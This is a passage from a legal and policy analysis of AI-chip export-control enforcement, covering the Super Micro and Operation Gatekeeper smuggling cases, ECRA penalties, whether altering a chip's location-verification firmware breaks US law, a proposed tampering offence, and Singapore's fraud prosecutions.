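The Washington Times (2026) suggested that looser rules on H200 chips, in force since January 2026, could complicate the prosecution. This seems a fairly weak legal defence, because a later change of policy does not normally excuse earlier exports, and the indictment also covers B200 chips. It may be more persuasive to a jury, which will hear that H200 sales to China threatened national security and also that the government has since begun to allow some of them. Taiwanese prosecutors also indicted nine people in August for allegedly helping to forge documents that covered up illegal server exports, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026), which quotes Ars Technica.

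### Relabelled chips in Operation Gatekeeper

Mislabeling is also alleged in Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas investigation that became public in December 2025. The labels in that case allegedly disguised real NVIDIA chips, whereas those in the Super Micro case allegedly made worthless replicas look like real servers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, workers in US warehouses replaced the NVIDIA labels with the name of a fake company, SANDKYAN, and the export papers then described the goods as generic computer parts.

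In *Criminal Complaint*, BIS special agent Tyler Fox (2025) described how investigators got their evidence. On 10 May 2025 they received information about pallets of NVIDIA chips in a New Jersey warehouse. Two days later agents, one of them undercover, visited and watched people changing the labels. BIS then detained the chips. The buyers thought the undercover agent had stolen them, and one of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million for their release if somebody could inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, who ran an IT company in Virginia, allegedly helped find six inspectors and agreed that they should not mention China. Yuan and others also worked on a false story to tell BIS.

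When a contact in China told one of Yuan's employees to put fake labels on another batch, Yuan allegedly said to leave them off because they could cause problems. The employee, who later cooperated with investigators, removed the NVIDIA labels and did not replace them.

The complaint charges Yuan with conspiring to violate ECRA. It treats relabelling as evidence that the people involved knew the export was illegal, not as a separate offence. Knowingly filing false export information, however, is a federal crime in its own right. Exporters must file accurate information with the government for any shipment worth $2,500 or more, and for cheaper goods that need a licence. Prosecutors can therefore charge someone with a specific offence for knowingly calling an H200 an "adapter" on an export form, but many data-centre usage logs are not subject to a comparable duty.

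By December 2025, the Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export activities involving at least $160 million worth of chips. Yuan was in custody, and so was Fanyue Gong, a New York businessman whose workers allegedly changed the labels.

### Penalties under ECRA

Under 50 U.S.C. 4819, ECRA's general penalty section, a person who wilfully violates the Act or conspires to do so faces a fine of up to $1 million, and an individual also faces up to 20 years in prison. That fine is small compared with the sums in these cases, but federal sentencing law alternatively allows a fine of up to twice the gross gain or loss from an offence. Hsu's company faces a fine on that basis.

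BIS can impose civil penalties without going to criminal court. The maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and Commerce's inflation adjustment of January 2025 raised it to $374,474. For AI servers, twice the transaction value is usually greater, since a single server can cost more than half the fixed sum and an order usually contains many. BIS generally does not have to prove that a company knew it was breaking the rules, and it needs to show only that a violation more likely than not occurred. An administrative case is therefore much easier to win than a prosecution, though it cannot send anyone to prison.

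BIS can also deny a company its export privileges. After a conviction under ECRA or for certain related offences, including smuggling, the denial can last up to ten years. In an emergency, BIS can issue a renewable temporary order for 180 days. Denial orders also bar others from supplying the company with goods subject to the EAR, which makes them useful against foreign firms. But they do little to a shell company that wants no more chips, as would a refusal by NVIDIA to sell.

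Finally, anyone convicted under ECRA's criminal provisions must forfeit their interest in the goods and any proceeds of the violation. Forfeiture works best when the goods have not left the country, because the government can't seize servers already running in China and can take only the money. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes a Florida case in which the government is seeking forfeiture of 50 H200 chips. In Gatekeeper, agents seized more than $50 million in NVIDIA products and cash.

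### How likely a penalty has to be

A simple sum shows what these penalties might achieve. Let V be the value of a deal, and suppose that the smuggler makes a profit of 30 per cent of V. If BIS imposes a penalty of twice the deal's value with probability p, the expected penalty is 2pV. It exceeds the profit when

2pV > 0.3V, or p > 0.15

The value of the deal cancels out, so the threshold is 15 per cent regardless of the deal's size. It depends heavily on the size of the penalty, as the following illustrative figures for a $100 million deal show.

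| What the smuggler loses if caught | Amount | Chance of penalty at which the expected loss equals the profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal fine of $1 million | $1 million | None is high enough |
| Fine of twice the profit | $60 million | 50% |
| Civil penalty of twice the deal's value | $200 million | 15% |
| The same civil penalty and forfeiture of all proceeds | $300 million | 10% |

The 15 per cent threshold assumes that BIS imposes the maximum penalty and collects all of it. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of goods to the Chinese company Huawei. This was a record for a standalone BIS administrative penalty, but it was only 27 per cent of the value of the sales. A smuggler with a 30 per cent margin could pay at that rate every time and still make money. Seagate's own margin must have been much lower, because BIS put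 the penalty at more than twice the company's profit on the sales. If BIS imposes the maximum but a company can pay only a quarter of it, the threshold rises from 15 to 60 per cent.

The sum also leaves out prison, which matters a great deal for someone like Liaw, who is 71 and faces up to 20 years on the ECRA charge alone. A long sentence may deter an executive with a home in California more than any fine, but it has less effect on a broker who stays out of reach. Punishment also comes slowly. Prosecutors date the start of the Super Micro scheme to about October 2023, and Sun will be sentenced nearly four years after that.

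The real chance of a penalty is probably below 15 per cent, but nobody has a complete count of smuggled chips, and the available estimate is too rough to rule out a higher figure. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers had sent China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. At an assumed $30,000 each, 660,000 H100s would be worth about $20 billion. Even if all $2.5 billion worth of Company-1's servers went to China, the largest known prosecution would cover only about 12.5 per cent of that. Other cases would add to this share, but charges do not always lead to penalties, and the companies that profited may never pay one.

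### More inspectors or more informers

The earlier example, with inspections at one site in ten, gave just under a 2 per cent chance of a penalty. On a $100 million deal with a penalty of twice its value, that is an expected loss of $3.8 million against a profit of $30 million. If BIS imposed a penalty in every case it detected but inspected no more sites, the chance would still be only 9.5 per cent. To pass 15 per cent, it could inspect four times as many sites (two in five) and secure a penalty twice as often (in two out of five cases it detects), which gives 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152.

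BIS is not staffed for that, and the ten employees it might gain under the Chip Security Act would have plenty of other work. The caseload is also growing. Constantin reported that shortly before Sun's plea became public, prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. The calculation assumes that an inspector spots 95 per cent of traces. If convincing replicas and a helpful auditor cut that to 50 per cent, the same programme would give an 8 per cent chance of a penalty. Training inspectors to demand signed replies from the chips could therefore be worth as much as hiring more inspectors.

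BIS can act quickly when it knows where to look. In Gatekeeper, agents were inside the New Jersey warehouse two days after they received the information. In the Super Micro case, the December 2025 inspection came seven months after the weeks in which $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. Many people could have told BIS sooner, including whoever built the thousands of replica servers and the workers who packed the real ones into unmarked boxes.

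The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would give people like these a reason to come forward by paying whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. If BIS imposed a $200 million penalty on a $100 million deal, a whistleblower could receive $20 million to $60 million. By comparison, the alleged conspirators in Gatekeeper offered the undercover agent $1 million to return the chips. The possible award would also make every new accomplice a risk to the others, and such a scheme needs warehouse workers, drivers and a cooperative auditor.

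This is likely to be cheaper than quadrupling inspections, but BIS would still need staff to read the tips and separate real diversion from grudges against former employers. The awards would also be limited if the government pays them only from money it collects. If a shell company has $5 million left when BIS catches it, an informer could get at most $1.5 million, perhaps years later and after losing a job. The people with the best information about a thinly funded smuggler may then have little reason to take the risk.

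An award also requires a violation that BIS can punish. A warehouse worker who reports servers leaving for China is describing diversion, which ECRA plainly covers. But if an engineer reports that her employer altered the firmware on its own chips without moving them, the employer may have broken no rule.

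## Can an owner be prosecuted for altering its own chip?

Whether a company breaks US law by altering its own chips depends on which statute a prosecutor uses. Suppose the Kuala Lumpur company owns the forty servers outright and kept them in the licensed building. On its managers' orders, an engineer altered the mechanism so that the chips stopped giving accurate replies to location checks, and a colleague edited the usage log to cover this up. Suppose also that a US court can reach the company, though in practice that may be the hardest part. No court appears to have decided such a case, so the answers below are inferences from the wording of the statutes and from cases about other machines, including printers and garage doors.

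### Hacking law and the owner's permission

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main federal law against hacking. Under the official text in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, most of its offences require that someone accessed a computer "without authorization" or went beyond the access they had. The company's obvious defence is that it owns the servers, so it decides who may use them, and that it told its engineer to do the work.

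The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police officer used his own valid login to look up a number plate in a police database for money, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The Court ruled for the officer by six votes to three, as the Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains, because he was entitled to get that information from the database, even though his purpose was improper. Under this "gates-up-or-down" test, whether someone breaks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by opening a folder depends on whether they have access to it, not on their reason for opening it.

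A prosecutor's best argument is that the signature check on NVIDIA's firmware is a closed gate, because the owner can run its own programs on the chip but cannot normally change the firmware. The Act's definition of exceeding access covers altering information as well as obtaining it. In a footnote, the Court left open whether only technical barriers count or also limits in contracts and policies. A prosecutor could therefore cite the export licence or NVIDIA's terms as well as the signature check.

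An owner who bypasses a manufacturer's lock on its own chip probably does not commit unauthorised access. The lock makes access difficult, but permission normally comes from whoever has rights over the machine, and NVIDIA has sold the chip. Otherwise, a farmer who bypassed a lock in his own tractor's software would be guilty of hacking. The most general access offence also requires the offender to obtain information, and a company that disables a location check learns nothing new.

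Another offence in the Act does not require unauthorized access. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, code or command and thereby intentionally causes "damage without authorization" to a protected computer. Damage means any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, which describes both a disabled location check and a doctored log quite well. The maximum sentence is ten years if the damage affects ten or more protected computers in a year, and the company altered forty. But the damage must be unauthorized, and owners are free to wipe their own disks. The licence may forbid the company to disable the check, but that does not give BIS the role of authorizing changes to the company's computers.

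The prosecution may have a stronger case if it focuses on NVIDIA's own server. If the engineer made the chips send false replies, the server would store false data, which NVIDIA never agreed to. However, NVIDIA built the server to receive replies from customers, and the server would have stored exactly what the company sent. If a false entry were enough to count as damage, lying about one's age on a website could be a federal crime. The Supreme Court was worried about this kind of result in *Van Buren*.

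A broader case for applying the CFAA to AI chips rests on the Act's definitions and on national security. The Act defines a computer as a high-speed device that performs logical, arithmetic or storage functions, which plainly covers a server full of AI chips. A protected computer can be outside the United States if its use affects US commerce. Chips also train models that generate information, possibly harming US national security. But this case leaves out authorization, and a company that produces information on its own machines has not taken it from anybody. The Act's provision on national security concerns damage to computers used by or for the US government, and the company's machines are not used that way.

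The CFAA is therefore unlikely to apply to an owner who alters its own chip. It works much better against outsiders, such as a customer who rents time on the servers and breaks into the owner's controls to switch off the checks.

### Copyright law and the firmware

Owning a chip does not mean owning the copyright in its firmware, so section 1201 of the copyright statute looks like a more promising basis for prosecution. Congress added it in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), mainly to stop people from breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 12* contains the text, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Circumventing includes bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Section 1204 makes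 this a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison for a first offence, if the person acts wilfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain.

A location check reports where a chip is but does not control access to anything, so a company that disables it gains no new access to NVIDIA's code. A prosecutor would have to rely on some other access control that the engineer bypassed along the way. The case would be reasonable if the engineer decrypted NVIDIA's firmware to make the change. It would be weaker if NVIDIA had only signed the firmware, because a signature lets the chip reject altered code but does not stop anyone from reading the original.

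The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* covers two appeals court decisions from 2004 that help the company. In *Lexmark*, a printer maker used an electronic handshake to reject rivals' toner cartridges, and another firm sold a chip that imitated the handshake. The Sixth Circuit held that the handshake did not control access to the printer's program, because anyone who bought the printer could read the program from its memory. The buyer of an AI server can make the same argument if the server's firmware is readable.

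*Chamberlain* concerned a universal remote control that opened another company's garage doors. Patently-O's *Chamberlain Group v. Skylink Technologies* (2004) reports the Federal Circuit's holding that the DMCA creates new grounds of liability but no new property right. A copyright owner must therefore show a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and a right that copyright protects. Kerr's *Federal Circuit on the DMCA* quotes the court's admission that this rule "may create some uncertainty". The company in Kuala Lumpur would argue that it wanted to hide its chips, not to copy NVIDIA's code. The prosecution could reply that altered firmware is an unauthorized adaptation of NVIDIA's program, which copyright law restricts. It might also prefer to bring the case in California, because the Ninth Circuit rejected *Chamberlain*'s requirement in a 2010 case about software that played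 a video game automatically.

The result could be different for a chip that needs permission to run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposed "operating licenses". A security module on the chip would stop it from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed a key. If the module also locked the firmware, bypassing it would look far more like the circumvention that section 1201 prohibits. Copyright law may therefore protect a kill switch better than a location check, although the Chip Security Act avoids requiring kill switches.

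The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 of Title 17* explains that the permanent exemptions apply only in the specific circumstances the statute defines. They include encryption research, security testing, and reverse engineering to make programs work together. Security testing needs the permission of the computer's owner or operator, which the company could give itself. But the testing must be done in good faith and solely to find or fix a flaw, and weeks of false replies followed by a doctored log are hard to explain as good-faith testing. Another exemption lets people disable software that secretly collects personal information, but it covers a natural person's online activities, not the location of a company's server.

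The Librarian of Congress can also grant temporary exemptions every three years. The October 2024 exemptions cover good-faith security research and the repair of several types of device, such as cars and consumer electronics. Data-centre servers do not appear to fit any of the repair exemptions. A technician who bypasses a firmware lock to fix a server may therefore have less protection than a researcher who bypasses it to study the lock.

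A charge under section 1201 is possible if the engineer broke encryption, but that section protects copyright owners rather than BIS's ability to track chips. If NVIDIA, as copyright owner, authorized the alteration, there would be no circumvention, even if BIS had lost track of all forty servers.

### The licence and the records

The export licence is a much better basis for a case. BIS's *Part 764*, the section of the EAR that lists violations and penalties, prohibits anyone from acting contrary to a licence or failing to do what it requires. The company's licence requires it to answer location checks, and it stopped giving accurate answers. Owning the chips is no defence, because the company received them on that condition. A civil penalty would not generally depend on what the managers knew. A criminal case would require proof of wilfulness, and the edited log would be good evidence of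 that.

The company's best defence would be the wording of the licence. If it requires only that the chips "support" location checks, disabling the checks may not clearly breach the licence. If the distributor holds the licence, BIS could accuse the company of causing or permitting the distributor's violation, but would need to explain what the licence required of the company and how the company was told of those requirements.

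Part 764 forbids anyone to use, store, sell or service an item knowing that a violation has occurred in connection with it. On a literal reading, the company could commit a new violation by continuing to run the forty servers, and a repair firm that knew about the breach could commit one by servicing them. Part 764 also prohibits any action taken with intent to evade the EAR or a licence. If the company disabled the checks to prepare for a sale to China, BIS could use this rule before any chips moved. But if the chips came with no condition about location checks and the company planned no diversion, it is hard to say what it was evading.

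The edited log is a separate problem because BIS's record-keeping rules, *Part 762*, may not cover it. The rules apply to people in the United States or abroad whom the EAR require to keep records. They cover contracts, correspondence, financial records and other documents about export transactions, but a log of who used which server is not obviously about an export. BIS can rely on the licence instead, because the licence requires the log and Part 764 also makes it a violation to break a licence's record-keeping requirements.

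If Part 762 covers the log, the company must keep the original in the form it was created. It may keep a reproduction instead, but only in a system that preserves the first version and records every change, who made it and when, in a way that nobody can later alter. A hash chain that logged each correction and who made it, with its latest hash held by an outsider, would meet much of this requirement. The company could still correct an honest mistake by adding a dated entry, but it could not replace a customer's name without leaving a sign of the old one.

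The company must generally keep these records for five years after the latest of the export, any known re-export or diversion, or any other end of the transaction. If BIS or another agency asks for a record, including informally, the company may not destroy it without written permission, even after the five years have passed. Part 762 also requires people abroad to produce their records on request.

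Penalties for poor records can be very small. Export Law Blog reported that Hardinge, a New York machine-tool maker, agreed to pay BIS $3,000 for failing to keep records of exports to Israel. That is less than 1 per cent of the current fixed maximum for one violation. BIS also treats accidental loss of records, such as from a flood or a computer virus, as a minor or technical violation if there are no aggravating factors. A manager who has deleted a damaging log therefore has an incentive to blame a virus. An outside copy of the fingerprints could expose a false replacement for the deleted log, though it could not recover the original.

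The EAR also prohibit altering a licence or an "export control document" without permission. That term mainly means papers such as licences, applications and their supporting documents, and shipping records, so it probably doesn't cover the log. The company would be at more risk under this rule if it edited a log that it had submitted in support of a licence application.

### False statements and obstruction

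The case becomes much simpler if the site manager falsely tells a BIS officer that nothing has changed since delivery. Part 764 prohibits false or misleading statements to BIS during an investigation, in reports the EAR require, and in connection with exports and other activities the EAR regulate. It also prohibits concealing a material fact.

Part 764 also reaches some people who make no new statement, because it treats every earlier statement to BIS as continuing in effect and requires the person who made it to notify BIS in writing, immediately, of any material change. Suppose the company said in its licence application that all 200 servers would answer location checks, then disabled the checks on forty of them. It would have to correct that statement even if no inspector ever asked, and failing to do so would be a separate violation from the alteration. A second-hand buyer who had made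 no statement to BIS would not have this duty.

A federal prosecutor could also use 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general offence of making false statements to the government. The speaker must have knowingly and wilfully made a false statement that was material to a matter within a federal agency's authority. A statement is material if it could naturally influence the agency's decision, even if the agency did not believe it, so it would be no defence that BIS already knew about the forty servers. The speaker does not have to be under oath. The maximum sentence is normally five years.

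The manager's best defence is that he did not know his statement was false, because the engineer never told him about the alteration. If he spoke only to NVIDIA's auditor, prosecutors would also have to link the audit to the work of BIS, as they would for a conspiracy charge. The offence also covers active concealment of a material fact, but courts generally require a legal duty to disclose that fact. Part 764's requirement to correct earlier statements could create that duty.

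Editing the log could lead to a longer sentence, of up to 20 years, under 18 U.S.C. 1519. This law covers anyone who knowingly alters or falsifies a record, document or "tangible object", intending to obstruct a federal investigation or the proper administration of a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The investigation does not have to have started, so if the company edited the log because it expected BIS to ask for it, the offence was complete once the edit was made. The company could answer that it was hiding the problem from a customer or from NVIDIA and never thought about BIS.

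Section 1519 might even cover the chip. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a fisherman accused of having undersized fish thrown overboard to hide them from the authorities. The main opinion limited the section's term "tangible object" to things people use to record or preserve information, which excludes fish. A server that stores logs and measurements of its own software probably qualifies. This would be a new use of the section, so a careful prosecutor would add a charge about the chip to one about the log rather than rely on the chip charge alone.

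Lying is easier to punish than tampering because people have a general right to change their own property but no right to deceive a federal agency. BIS can punish an alteration only if a rule or condition prohibits it, whereas it can punish a false answer to any question it was entitled to ask, provided the person answering knew the truth. The evidence of a lie is also usually better, since a false letter has a date and a signature, while a failed attestation check may not show who changed the software. But there is no lie to punish unless someone makes a false statement or fails in a duty to correct one. An owner with no licence conditions, no required log and no earlier statements to BIS can disable the mechanism, say nothing and commit no clear offence.

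### Drafting a specific offence

Congress could close this gap with an offence that applied to the chip no matter who owned it or what the original licence said. This would be safer than leaving it to BIS, because ECRA mainly gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers, and a foreign owner who alters a chip in its own building is not transferring anything.

A statute could make it an offence to knowingly disable, alter or deceive a chip security mechanism with intent to prevent a verifier from learning the chip's true location, user or condition. This wording is a suggestion and does not come from any bill. The word "deceive" matters, as "mislead" did in the 2025 versions of the Chip Security Act, because an offence limited to physical or software changes would not cover replica servers like those in the Super Micro case.

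The required mental element determines how many honest people the offence would catch.

| Mental element | Botched software update | Engineer switches off the check to repair a server | Engineer switches off the check to hide a sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (strict liability) | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
| Knew that the act would disable the check | Not guilty | Guilty unless there is a repair exception | Guilty |
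| Also intended to mislead a verifier | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| Wilful, meaning knew that the act was unlawful | Not guilty | Guilty only if the engineer knew it was unlawful | Guilty only if the engineer knew it was unlawful |

Strict liability would make the crime easy to prove, but it would be too harsh on honest operators. The company's 200 servers contain 1,600 chips. If one chip in a thousand fails to answer each day for an innocent reason, as in the earlier example, an honest operator would commit 584 offences a year. Requiring wilfulness could let guilty people escape, because an engineer in Malaysia may know exactly what he is hiding but nothing about US law. Intent to mislead seems the best standard for the crime. Congress could add a civil penalty for an operator who knows that a mechanism has failed and does not report or repair it within, say, 14 days. Innocent operators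 would have time to fix faults, and guilty ones could not avoid the penalty by claiming that a six-month outage was an accident.

Supplying tampering tools should be a separate offence, because one seller can serve hundreds of data centres. Section 1201 is a useful model. It prohibits trafficking in a product that is designed primarily for circumvention, has only limited commercial use for anything else, or is marketed for circumvention. Any one of these is enough, so a seller cannot escape liability just by calling a tool "diagnostic software". But a firmware tool that repair shops use every day would remain legal unless somebody sold it as a way to defeat location checks. Devices with both honest and dishonest uses pose the same problem for laws against tampering with truck tachographs and vehicle emission controls.

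The law on corporate liability would need less change. Under federal law, a company is generally responsible for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Kuala Lumpur company could therefore be guilty even if its written policy prohibited tampering. This rule is fair when managers ordered the tampering, but harsher when an engineer acted alone to hide a mistake. Congress could instead copy the UK Bribery Act 2010, which makes a company liable for failing to prevent bribery but gives it a defence if it had adequate procedures. For chips, these could include requiring two people to approve firmware changes and sending log fingerprints to an outsider. The defence should not be available to a company whose senior managers took part.

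A law against tampering needs an exception for security researchers, who have to attack the chips' security mechanisms to find weaknesses before smugglers do. CNAS recommended government-run testing, bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), and a public prize for finding vulnerabilities in the security features of existing AI chips. Without an exception, entrants might fear prosecution. Requiring proof of intent would protect most of them, but an explicit exception would be more reassuring.

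The security-testing exemption in section 1201 does not quite fit this purpose because it requires permission from the owner or operator, who may be the suspect. Requiring NVIDIA's permission would also be a mistake, since the company could block research that might embarrass it. A better rule would require researchers to notify BIS in advance, use lawfully obtained chips and report any flaws to the manufacturer. The exemption for encryption research already depends partly on whether the researcher told the copyright owner about the findings and whether publication was meant to advance knowledge or to help infringers.

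The repair exception could similarly let a technician switch off the mechanism for as long as the work required, if the operator recorded the chip's identity, the reason and the times, and restored the mechanism afterwards. An operator that disabled forty servers for weeks and claimed it was maintenance would have to produce forty repair records or invent them. If the law required those records and BIS could demand them, inventing them would be an offence that prosecutors already know how to prove.

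## Singapore, China and the limits of cross-border enforcement

Even with a well-drafted US offence, American agents could not arrest anyone at the Kuala Lumpur company, because they have no power of arrest in Malaysia. Singapore has partly avoided this problem by bringing charges without relying on US export law. On 27 February 2025, its prosecutors charged three men over servers that may have contained NVIDIA chips.

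### Fraud on the supplier

Two of the men, Alan Wei and Aaron Woon, were senior managers of Aperia, a group of Singapore companies. The third, Li Ming, is a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life. According to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025), prosecutors alleged that Li told a supplier in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user of some servers. They also alleged that Wei and Woon told a supplier in 2024 that servers would go only to the authorised end user. The servers went to Malaysia, and Bangkok Post's *Singapore case raises questions about US chip export curbs* reported that the authorities did not yet know where they went after that.

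The charge was fraud because Singapore does not enforce US export controls. Its foreign minister said at the time that the country applies internationally agreed export controls but has no legal duty to enforce another government's unilateral ones. Re-exporting a server against US rules is therefore not in itself a crime in Singapore, but lying to the company that sold it can be. Under section 424A of the Penal Code, a dishonest or fraudulent false representation carries a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

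Prosecutors have to prove that the accused knowingly made false statements to the suppliers, but not which chips were in the servers or that any server reached China. The main evidence is likely to be emails and end-user statements, which are much easier to obtain than a server in a Chinese data centre.

The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reported new charges in July 2026, which allege that Aperia's managers misled Dell, Super Micro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025. Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, is now also a defendant. Because fraud can produce criminal proceeds, prosecutors could add money-laundering charges. Wei spent more than S$38 million in alleged gains on a house, according to the Straits Times' later *Nvidia chips case* report. Police value the house at about S$55 million and have barred anyone from selling it.

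In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, who was an officer of two companies that bought from Aperia. Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reported that the companies had acquired 917 servers for more than US$100 million. Prosecutors do not need to show that Shi lied to Dell. They allege that his companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Shi faces up to ten years in prison on each of 41 charges, so a buyer further down the chain can be at serious risk too. (The average price was only about $110,000 a server, which is low for a machine with eight top NVIDIA chips and may explain why the police say only that the servers might contain them.)

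None of these charges had led to a reported conviction by mid-November 2026. Wei's lawyers say he and the three Aperia companies will contest all the charges against them, and have asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time. Regulatory flux would be a better argument against an export-control charge than against a charge of lying to Dell. Shi is due back in court on 4 January 2027.

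Like most US false-statement charges, a charge under section 424A requires someone to have lied. False replies from an altered chip might count as a lie. Section 424A resembles section 2 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006, which covers false statements submitted to machines. A Singapore court could treat a false location sent to NVIDIA's server the same way, though this would be a new use of the offence.

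### What is known about Megaspeed

Singapore has had less success with Megaspeed, the cloud company whose Malaysian landlord ended its contract in April 2026. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* gives the official chronology. In February 2025, police and customs officers began investigating several companies, including Megaspeed, for suspected false declarations about servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. On 24 June 2025, BIS officers checked Megaspeed's goods and documents, and Singapore says it first learned of US interest in the company from this check. The same day, police interviewed Alice Huang, then one of the people who controlled Megaspeed, and impounded her passport.

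To prove a false declaration, the police needed to compare the company's account with where the servers had gone. Berita Harian's *MHA* reported that the police asked US authorities in July 2025 to get Super Micro to cooperate. From September they made repeated requests to the Justice Department and the FBI but received only limited help. In February 2026 the police and the Attorney-General's Chambers concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. The police gave her a stern warning for understating her role in the company, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

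The US government says it has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. It had disclosed no charges as of its statement of 16 November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation alleging that Megaspeed bought about $2 billion of NVIDIA chips and made them available to Chinese companies. US officials reportedly also suspect that Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, Beijing denies the spying claim, and Singapore did not investigate Huang for espionage.

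The lack of evidence is surprising, because the two governments had cooperated on the inspection. It may be because the Justice Department had taken over the US criminal investigation, and prosecutors are often reluctant to share evidence from a live case, though neither government has given this reason. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said only that "not all of it was forthcoming", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

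### Making a rule and enforcing it abroad

Under international law, a state's power to make a rule is separate from its power to enforce it by arrest, search or seizure. A state can make rules about conduct abroad on several accepted grounds. It can regulate conduct that begins or ends on its own territory, and its own nationals wherever they are. Under the protective principle, it can also criminalize certain threats to its security by foreigners abroad, such as forging its passports. Some states claim jurisdiction when the victim is their national, and any state may punish a few crimes, such as piracy.

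A shipment from California to Singapore is an easy case for US enforcement because it starts on US territory. The case is much harder when a Malaysian company sells a Taiwanese-made server to a buyer in Thailand, because the server itself is the only link to the United States.

The EAR nevertheless apply to many such servers. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* lists four ways in which an item can be subject to them:

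- It is of US origin, wherever it now is.
- Somebody exported it from the United States.
- It is foreign-made but contains more than a minimum share of US content, which is generally 25 per cent, or 10 per cent for some destinations.
- It is the direct product of certain US technology, or of production equipment that depends on US technology. This is the foreign direct product rule.

The foreign direct product rule matters most for AI chips, because a factory in Taiwan usually makes them with US technology. In 2023 BIS extended it to chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. Such a company cannot avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Dubai. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign-made chip subject to the EAR remains so when built into a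 foreign-made server.

Re-exporting such a server from Singapore to Malaysia, or transferring it to a new user within Malaysia, may therefore need a US licence even if no American is involved.

Other countries have long objected to the US applying its export controls abroad. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made under US licences. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, so their origin does not give a state jurisdiction over the people who hold them. The administration withdrew the measures within months. The best US argument today is the protective principle, which lets a state act against conduct abroad that threatens its security. Advanced chips have military uses, but it is debatable whether a rented server in Thailand threatens US security in the way a forged passport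 does.

Even if US law applies to conduct abroad, the United States cannot enforce it there on its own. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A US grand jury can indict a manager who has never left Malaysia, but the FBI cannot arrest him there or seize his servers unless Malaysia agrees.

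### One server in three countries

Suppose BIS licenses a server for a data centre in Singapore. In June a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply fast enough to show that its chips are within 200 km, which rules out Singapore. In August the replies stop, and an informer says it is in Shenzhen. (If it had gone only to the Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, a timed reply might not have revealed the move.)

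Singapore could charge the buyer with defrauding the supplier, or with making a false customs declaration when the server left. The United States could charge the buyer with an unlicensed re-export, but it would need to get a defendant into custody. Singapore's police can search the data centre and order the company to produce its logs. BIS officers need permission, and Head Topics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February* describes the June 2025 check at Megaspeed as voluntary.

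Wong says that Singapore tracks the chips in its own data centres and will help the US authorities check them. But The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* reported that 1 per cent of NVIDIA's chips are used in Singapore, although sales there accounted for 22 per cent of the company's revenue. Most of the chips sold there go straight to other countries. Some of Megaspeed's chips never physically entered Singapore. Wong said this limited what his government could investigate, according to ABC Color's *Singapur afirma que sigue investigando si Megaspeed desvió chips de EE.UU* (2026).

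In Malaysia, the offence would be exporting the server without a permit. Since 14 July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit under its Strategic Trade Act 2010 to export US-origin high-performance AI chips or move them through the country. Companies must also give 30 days' notice. Malaysian customs officers can stop a shipment and prosecutors can charge the exporter, regardless of what the exporter told a supplier in Singapore. BIS would again need consent to inspect.

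The buyer in China has probably broken no Chinese law by possessing the server, though he may have committed a customs offence if he did not declare it. A US indictment would have little immediate effect, because China has no extradition treaty with the United States and does not extradite its own citizens. BIS can visit a Chinese company only through China's Ministry of Commerce.

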